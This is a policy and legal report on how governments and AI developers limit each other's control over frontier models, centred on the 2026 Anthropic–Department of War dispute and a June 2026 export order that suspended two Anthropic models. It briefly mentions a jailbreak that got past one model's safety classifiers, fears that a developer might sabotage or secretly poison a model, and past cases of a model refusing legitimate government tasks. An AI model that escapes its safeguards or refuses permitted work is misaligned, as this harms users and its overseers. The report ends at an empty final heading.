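# How states and AI developers might recognise limits on one another's control over frontier AI systems

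## What it means to control a frontier system and to accept a limit on it

A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the computers that train and run it. Only a few organisations build such systems, most of them private companies in the United States and China. The word "developer" here also covers a state project that does the same work. Governments train few of these models themselves, but they regulate developers and buy from them, and they can block developers' sales or, as a last resort, take them over. Control is divided, and the parties that share it often disagree about who has the final word. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the government's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) clashed over military uses of those models. Whether companies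 and governments can accept limits on one another's control depends first on what that control consists of.

### Six decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for frontier AI, describes control as a cross-border chain from the model to the computers, the application and the deployment, with no organisation holding all of it. The chain is easier to follow through the decisions made about one model. Suppose an American company plans a model called Alder. It will rent computers from a cloud provider and hopes to sell access to a US government agency and a group of hospitals abroad.

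The company first needs compute, the computing power to train and run a model. It decides how much to seek, but the cloud provider decides whether to rent it out. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10^26 FLOP has emerged as the threshold for extra scrutiny. The paper goes further and proposes that, because advanced chips are scarce, governments could let only developers that submit to oversight gather enough of them for a risky run. Access to compute would then work as a licence to train, which the United States does not require. But FLOP is only a stand-in for capability, so a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a frontier system below the threshold.

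The decision to train comes closest to being the developer's alone. The developer chooses the data, the length of the run and when to stop. The 2025 paper lists several duties for developers: notifying the government before a frontier run, informing it about security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. These duties would keep a government informed but would not give it a veto.

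Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run the model. Alder's weights are stored on the cloud provider's machines, and the developer controls access to them. If the developer gives the agency a copy to run on its own secure computers, the agency also takes over most of the later decisions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a conflict like Anthropic's does not arise when the government controls the weights. That is a little too strong, because a contract could still forbid certain uses, but the supplier could no longer detect those uses or cut them off. The developer could also make Alder an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It could never reverse that decision, and, as *Who Can Say No?* points out, there would then be no company in which to place a supervisor.

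Formal control over a model's release seems to differ from real control. Formally, the developer picks the date and the customers. An executive order of June 2026 invites American developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Yet *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites reports that leading developers have accepted government approval rights over the customers for their most advanced systems. The government of the hospitals' country can keep Alder out of its market but cannot make the company release it there.

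A developer releases a model under terms of use, which it writes and a large customer may negotiate. Within those terms, the customer decides what to do with the model. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out the case for each side having the last word. The developer usually knows more about how to test the model and about the signs of catastrophic risk, so anyone who mainly fears an irreversible mistake will want the developer to decide. But the developer does not know the full circumstances of each use. A sensible rule for using Alder on a ward requires the hospitals' knowledge of their patients as well as the developer's knowledge of how Alder tends to fail.

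The last decision is switching the model off. The developer can stop serving Alder, the cloud provider can shut down the machines, and the home government can order either of them to act. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that an administrative order can withdraw a model used through a commercial interface at any time and without notice. In 2026 the US government used an export control to do this, a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons. Legal commentators cited in the paper called it the first enforcement of such controls against access to a running model; earlier cases had concerned shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The hospitals and their government have no say in these decisions. They would face the same problem with a Chinese supplier, because China has its own export controls and could restrict later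 models. But no order to the developer can stop the hospitals from running weights that are already on their own computers.

### Accepting a limit, obeying it and being unable to cross it

A limit bars a party from making a particular decision about a system, or allows it only on stated conditions. For example, a company might be barred from releasing Alder until the government has tested it, and a government agency might be barred from using Alder to select targets. Mutual recognition of limits means that each party is under a limit and openly accepts both its own and the other's. The two limits usually concern different decisions, because companies and governments control different decisions.

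Suppose the law forbids Alder's developer from selling abroad, and the developer makes no foreign sales. It may accept the law, it may think the law absurd but fear the fine, or it may have no computers to spare for foreign customers. The developer recognises the limit only in the first case, but an outsider would see the same lack of foreign sales in all three.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished accepting a rule from merely yielding to it. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he described a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money. Hart observed that the man was "obliged" to pay, but nobody would say that he had an obligation to. According to Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), a person who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises others who do not, lets others make the same criticism,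 and expresses that criticism in words such as "ought" and "wrong". The person may accept the rule for any motive, including a calculation of long-term self-interest.

That last point makes the idea usable for companies and states, because nobody has to show that a government or a chief executive is sincere. A developer that withdraws a model under an order while suing to overturn it is obeying. One that breaks a limit, concedes the breach and accepts the criticism may still recognise the limit, though others will eventually lose patience with it. Hart was writing about people who live under a shared legal system, and his idea fits states and companies only loosely. Each has several people speaking for it and changes its leaders, so what one president or board accepts may mean little to the next. Still, the distinction helps predict how long a party will stay within a limit. Obedience tends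 to last as long as the threat behind it, and a party held back only by a lack of chips can exceed the limit once it gets them.

Five questions bring out what any particular limit amounts to:

1. Whom does it limit?
2. In which of the six decisions?
3. Who has accepted it, and how openly?
4. How can the other side check that the party is keeping to it (verification)?
5. What follows a breach (enforcement)?

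How much checking a limit needs depends on what it restricts. A promise not to train a model needs far more checking than a promise not to switch one off, because customers notice within minutes when a model stops working, whereas a training run in a closed data centre may leave little for an outsider to see.

### The forms a limit can take

A great deal also turns on the form in which the parties put the limit.

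| Form | Who can make it | Whom it binds in law | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States and international organisations | The parties; companies only through national law | Claims under international law |
| Political commitment | Governments and their agencies | Nobody | A political response |
| Statute or licence | A state | Companies and persons under its authority, and its own officials where the statute covers them | Fines, court orders, loss of the licence |
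| Contract | Any parties able to contract, including a government and a company | The parties | Damages, termination, arbitration |
| Voluntary accord | Companies, with or without governments | Nobody | Lost reputation, withdrawal by the others |
| Tacit restraint | Anyone | Nobody | The other side stops holding back |

This report takes its distinction between treaties, contracts and political commitments from *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis 2020), a set of guidelines for the legal advisory committee of the Organization of American States. International law governs treaties, while national law, or sometimes a body of non-state rules, governs contracts. A political commitment rests on moral duty or on the relations between the participants. A party may leave it without legal penalty, but until then the others have every reason to expect that party to do what it promised. Hollis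 adds that an agreement can place the whole burden on one side. Even a signed treaty may therefore fall short of mutual recognition.

A voluntary accord is a political commitment that includes companies. It has its own row because lawyers disagree about whether it belongs with the others. Hollis's definition allows for "other actors" besides states, but the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is drafting a narrower one. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported that the Commission's drafting committee limited the definition to states and international organisations and rejected the phrase "other entities" because readers might think it included private ones. The Commission's guidance on non-binding promises between governments will therefore not cover a government's promises to a developer.

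A document's title also does not settle whether it is binding. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has treated a joint press release as a binding agreement, as Hollis recounts. In 1974 it held France to public statements by its president and ministers that nuclear tests in the South Pacific would stop. The Commission's draft treats a clause declaring an agreement non-binding as "normally sufficient" evidence of the participants' intent, which leaves room for exceptions.

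### Why a company cannot sign a treaty

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Practice has since extended treaty-making to international organisations and, for some subjects, to bodies such as insurgent groups. Companies normally still cannot make treaties, even when a company's agreement with a state looks like an international settlement.

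The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's agreement looked that way. In 1932 Iran cancelled an older British oil concession, and Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. The Council's rapporteur helped bring the two sides to talks, the company and Iran signed a new concession in April 1933, and the rapporteur reported that the dispute between the two governments was finally settled. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain sued. The International Court of Justice could hear the case only if it concerned a treaty that Iran had accepted after September 1932, when Iran ratified its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Britain's treaties with Iran were older, so it argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments.

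In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the Court found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. The concession was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it and had no rights or obligations under it. The League's role in the talks did not change this, because Britain had only been protecting one of its nationals, and Iran had kept its one promise to Britain, which was to negotiate with the company. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro* (1952) nonetheless treats the contract as internationally significant. The majority did not decide whether Iran had wronged the company. If Alder's developer signed an agreement with a foreign ministry, Washington would likewise gain no treaty rights from it.

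A company can still hold a state to a contract, and one arbitration strongly supported this. According to TransLex's summary of *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), two American oil companies held fourteen concessions from Libya. A stabilisation clause prevented later changes to the petroleum rules from affecting the companies' contractual rights without their consent. Libya nationalised 51 per cent of their holdings in 1973 and the rest in 1974. It then refused to name an arbitrator, so the President of the International Court of Justice appointed the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy to decide alone.

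Dupuy agreed that a company is not a state and its contract is not a treaty. But he held that a company with an internationalised contract, one that international law helps to govern, has "specific international capacities" for interpreting and performing it. Although Libya had an unquestionable right to nationalise, it had used its sovereignty to make the promise, so it could not plead sovereignty as a reason to break it. The clause protected only these companies, for a fixed period, and left Libya free to legislate for everyone else. The award is weak authority, because a single arbitrator made it and Libya declined to defend the case. The outcome was also modest, as the parties settled for $152 million of Libyan crude oil and the companies dropped the proceedings.

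This reasoning matters to AI developers mostly when they deal with foreign governments. A foreign government could give Alder's developer a binding promise not to seize the weights or rewrite the terms of use, with an arbitrator to hear complaints. Dupuy did not extend the same protection to a state's own companies. He held that domestic law alone governs when a state nationalises the property of its nationals, so an American developer in a dispute with the US government has to rely on American law and any protections in its contract.

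## Anthropic and the Department of War: a developer's limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy allowed the department to use Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

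According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Once Anthropic supplies the model, it cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them and the recorder cannot block anything. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a contractor or the press, and its only remedy would have been a contract claim.

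For a long time, the department did not treat the restrictions as a danger. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The breakdown in February 2026

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, required every department contract for AI services to contain an "any lawful use" clause.

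Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions in an email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could resolve the first objection, but the second would seem to need new legislation. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

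At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That would mean treating the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a supply chain risk.

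Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

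Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who had called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat in his memorandum, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two statutes and a boycott

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the defence authorisation act for 2011, because it feared that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and has broader wording.

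| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same; an urgent national security interest allows him to act at once |
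| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result by November 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September; rehearing petition pending |

The dispute became two cases because there were separate routes to court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a supplier excluded under § 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both there and in California on 9 March. CGTN (2026) reported that no US company had publicly been designated a supply chain risk before.

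The formal designations applied to work for the department. Its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Hegseth's post went much further. Read literally, it would have required a company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer letters from civilian customers to stop doing one or the other. Neither statute gives the Secretary the power to impose that choice, and the government's lawyers later conceded that the order had no statutory basis.

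Before any court ruled, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, but the government did not rebut them.

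### The first rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a party likely to win its case. It suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation, and restored the situation as of the morning of 27 February. The department did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. At the hearing, the government's counsel had declined to accept an order against the contractor boycott, although nobody was defending it, and told Lin that the department would "take action as needed". The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency pause of the injunction.

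On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic similar help, denying a stay that would have suspended the § 4713 designation while the judges considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. They also found, as MeriTalk reported, that Anthropic had not shown that its speech was being chilled while the case was running.

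Denying a stay does not decide who is right, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. But their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. That view of what caused the designation would decide the free speech claim in September.

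### The August judgment

Lin gave her final decision on 27 August by summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial when the parties do not dispute the facts that matter. By then the government had filed the full record behind the § 3252 designation. The entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

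Anthropic's staff contradicted that warning, testifying that the company cannot access a deployed model and that the department and its cloud providers test every replacement model first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was "trust".

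Lin then considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. A retaliation claim requires protected speech, a government response that would deter an ordinary speaker, and proof that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the claimant shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The government argued that nothing Anthropic said in connection with a contract negotiation could be protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been arguing in public about a matter of great public importance. The government did not deny that its measures would deter people from speaking, but it contested the motive.

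Lin relied largely on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. Lin also pointed to a filing in which the government said it feared hidden changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. She read this as an admission that Anthropic would have been considered a risk even if it had accepted the department's terms. That inference is open to challenge, because Anthropic's refusal may have caused the distrust.

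The government has more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it governs. Lin held that this latitude did not apply, because only a sovereign can impose a ban across all agencies or a boycott by private firms. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on other grounds:

- **Due process.** The government labelled Anthropic an adversary and barred it from federal work without first telling the company why or letting it reply. A short exchange could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access.
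- **The definition.** Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary. A supplier that argues openly over contract terms does not fit it.
- **Procedure.** Nothing in the record shows that anyone considered milder measures. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.
- **Pretext.** Michael wrote the factual case one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin took this as a sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

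Lin set aside the designation, announced a permanent injunction and refused to suspend it for even seven days. She ruled against Anthropic on one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed the claims against agencies that had taken no action. The department may still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The September ruling and the petition for rehearing

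Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao seemed inclined towards the department at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the § 4713 designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

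The statutory question was whether Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design and operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic does so, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that § 4713, unlike the narrower § 3252, does not require bad intent. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive under § 3252. Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a passage that Anthropic later quoted, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) reports.

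This reasoning shifted the focus of the dispute from the contract to the model. The two restrictions at the centre of the negotiations were contractual, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov once it was deployed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, and it cited past occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. One refusal in the record before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

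The majority also rejected the remaining arguments. In its view, Hegseth could exclude the company outright rather than slowly review every system that used Claude. It found that a hearing after the exclusion satisfied due process because the government had a legitimate need to move fast. On reputational harm, the judges noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. They found no causal link between the company's advocacy and the designation, which they attributed to the contract dispute.

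Henderson objected that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malice, so it should cover only similar conduct. In her view, the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her worry about the ruling's breadth seems well founded. As National Law Review points out, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and any supplier that sends updates could "manipulate" its product.

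Hegseth responded the same day with a post that began "Confirmed" and repeated the supply chain label. His department's spokesman said that the ruling completely validated its position. Both statements were accurate only for the § 4713 designation, because Lin's judgment against the other designation was still in effect. That distinction is of limited value to contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises them to treat the § 4713 order as a duty currently in force, and reports no further action in California after Lin's permanent injunction. Contractors cannot use Anthropic's products to perform a federal contract that carries the ban. It is unclear whether this covers a tool that a contractor uses for all its business, such as accounting software built on Claude, so some may stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

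On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. That position is hard to defend given how widely the majority read the statute. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The petition was still pending in November, and the government's appeal against the March injunction had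 been on hold since both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

### Was it retaliation?

The two courts disagreed about whether the government retaliated in the same dispute, so their rulings do not settle the question. Lin's finding applies to the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit's finding applies to the § 4713 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the § 3252 designation.

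Both courts used timing to infer why the government acted against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit ruled out Anthropic's AI safety advocacy because the company had campaigned for years without punishment. Judge Lin ruled out Anthropic's restrictions because they had also been in place for years. Both courts overlooked that, within a few weeks in early 2026, Anthropic rejected a new demand and the rejection became a public fight. Timing alone cannot separate the effects of the rejection from those of the public fight.

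The measures themselves are better evidence. A department worried about an unreliable tool has reason to remove it from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department, but no obvious reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude or a boot supplier from using it on civilian business. The contract dispute can explain the § 4713 exclusion fairly well, but Lin's account explains the boycott better.

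### OpenAI's agreement with the department

Hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide the department with AI. They had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were telling the public as "straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the department as a customer, so his criticism is weak evidence about what the layer does.

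Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract, so OpenAI's agreement allows any lawful use unless he made an exception. The department's own lawyers would be the first to interpret what is lawful. Anthropic's two restrictions would have applied even to a use that those lawyers had approved.

A safety layer could nonetheless be a stronger limit than a contract term in one respect, because software can block a request when it is made, whereas a contract term can be enforced only after someone discovers a breach. The safety layer's effectiveness depends largely on who runs it, who can change it and who reads its records. A monitor can run inside a model's deployment without giving the developer any information, as with Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

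The September ruling could also affect OpenAI. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, a layer that blocks tasks could count too. OpenAI might then be safe from designation only while the department is content with the arrangement. Some OpenAI staff evidently saw a shared interest with Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities.

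### Should a vendor be able to restrict lawful military use?

The case for the department runs roughly as follows.

1. Voters choose the president and Congress, and these decide through law what the military may do.
2. Nobody elects a vendor.
3. A vendor that keeps a say over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on can hold up an operation.
4. The department should therefore buy only from vendors that permit every lawful use.

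Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the department, emphasises the third premise. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

The best evidence for this comes from Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said that Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. An officer in the middle of an operation would have had to wait for an answer or break the contract, but Anthropic could not have stopped an officer who went ahead. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, but the company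 did not try to stop it, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. The restrictions could have caused friction and delay, but "veto", the word Hegseth used, overstates them.

The first premise also has a gap, because a use can be lawful either because legislators considered and allowed it or because they never imagined it. Amodei's point about surveillance concerns uses of the second kind, and it is harder to say that elected representatives have decided anything about those. The natural remedy is for Congress to decide, and a company's usage policy is a poor substitute for a statute. But until Congress acts, the choice is between the executive's reading of old law and whatever its suppliers will agree to. The premise has little bearing on Anthropic's objection to Claude controlling autonomous weapons, because that objection is about how well Claude would do it, which the law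 doesn't affect.

Anthropic's case starts from the position of a seller.

1. A company may decline to sell, or may sell only on stated terms.
2. It may explain its reasons in public.
3. A government that dislikes the terms may buy elsewhere.
4. It may not use its powers as a sovereign to punish the company for speaking.
5. The measures of February and March 2026 were such a punishment.

The first premise has exceptions, such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use and which lets the government compel supply. The courts divided on the fifth premise. The department argued that cancelling its own contracts would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, because it also receives Claude inside other companies' products. That is a fair reason for a rule covering contractors' work for the department, but not for a boycott of unrelated business. Lin noted, however, that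 ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms and that Michael never raised the problem in his memorandum.

The two arguments conflict less than the dispute between their proponents suggests. Under the first, the department may choose suppliers that accept its terms. Anthropic never denied this. Amodei's statement of 26 February conceded that the department "makes military decisions", and he had offered to help it switch suppliers. Under the second, the state may not punish a critic. Hegseth would have satisfied both if he had only cancelled the contracts in February.

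The main disagreement is over what a developer can lose by refusing the department's terms. Under Lin's judgment, it risks losing the department as a customer. Under the September ruling, the department can treat the developer's restrictions as a security risk, and the developer may also lose every contractor that wants to use its model in the department's work. If that ruling survives, the developer of a model like Alder could still write limits on military use into its terms, but it would have to be rich enough to lose those customers or settle for limits the department will accept.

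## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the review of releases

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was about how one customer could use Claude. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led the company to withdraw its two newest models from every customer. Two weeks later, the government was also influencing when OpenAI could release its own models.

### The executive order of 2 June

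On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, and the two can together choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.

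Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners. Press reports often described it as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to a model.

Section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement, protects developers less than it seems to. It means only that the framework gives the government no new power to license models, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Section 5(c) prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The disclaimer was therefore at most a political commitment, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using a different law ten days later.

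### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners received it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

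At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The department uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a general rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to either model. According to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the government's records, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

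US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Ohio as well as one in Toronto, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials may have wanted that result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government meant to stop Fable for all users and used export law to do so. It relies on an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Those systems are as exposed to an American attacker as to a foreign one, which supports Transformer's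 reading.

### The disputed facts

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report triggered the order. According to press accounts summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the method gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

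Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report.

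This comparison is the most specific evidence on either side, but it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. The company also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's statement is the only public evidence of their agreement. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order.

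Even if Anthropic's account is right, the government had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards block those abilities in Fable 5, and Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. An official who hears that researchers have got past the safeguards cannot know within hours how large the gap is. If the government cuts off access to a model by mistake, it can restore it later, but it cannot undo a break-in at a power company. Mayer Brown doubts much of the department's legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence.

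The argument from uncertainty justifies a short emergency halt better than an 18-day shutdown. The shutdown also harmed security by taking strong tools away from people who defend computer systems, as critics quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard evaluation process and of proportionate remedies. As a milder remedy, Anthropic could have blocked all cybersecurity requests while both sides studied the report, so that ordinary users could keep the rest of Fable 5.

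### How the controls ended

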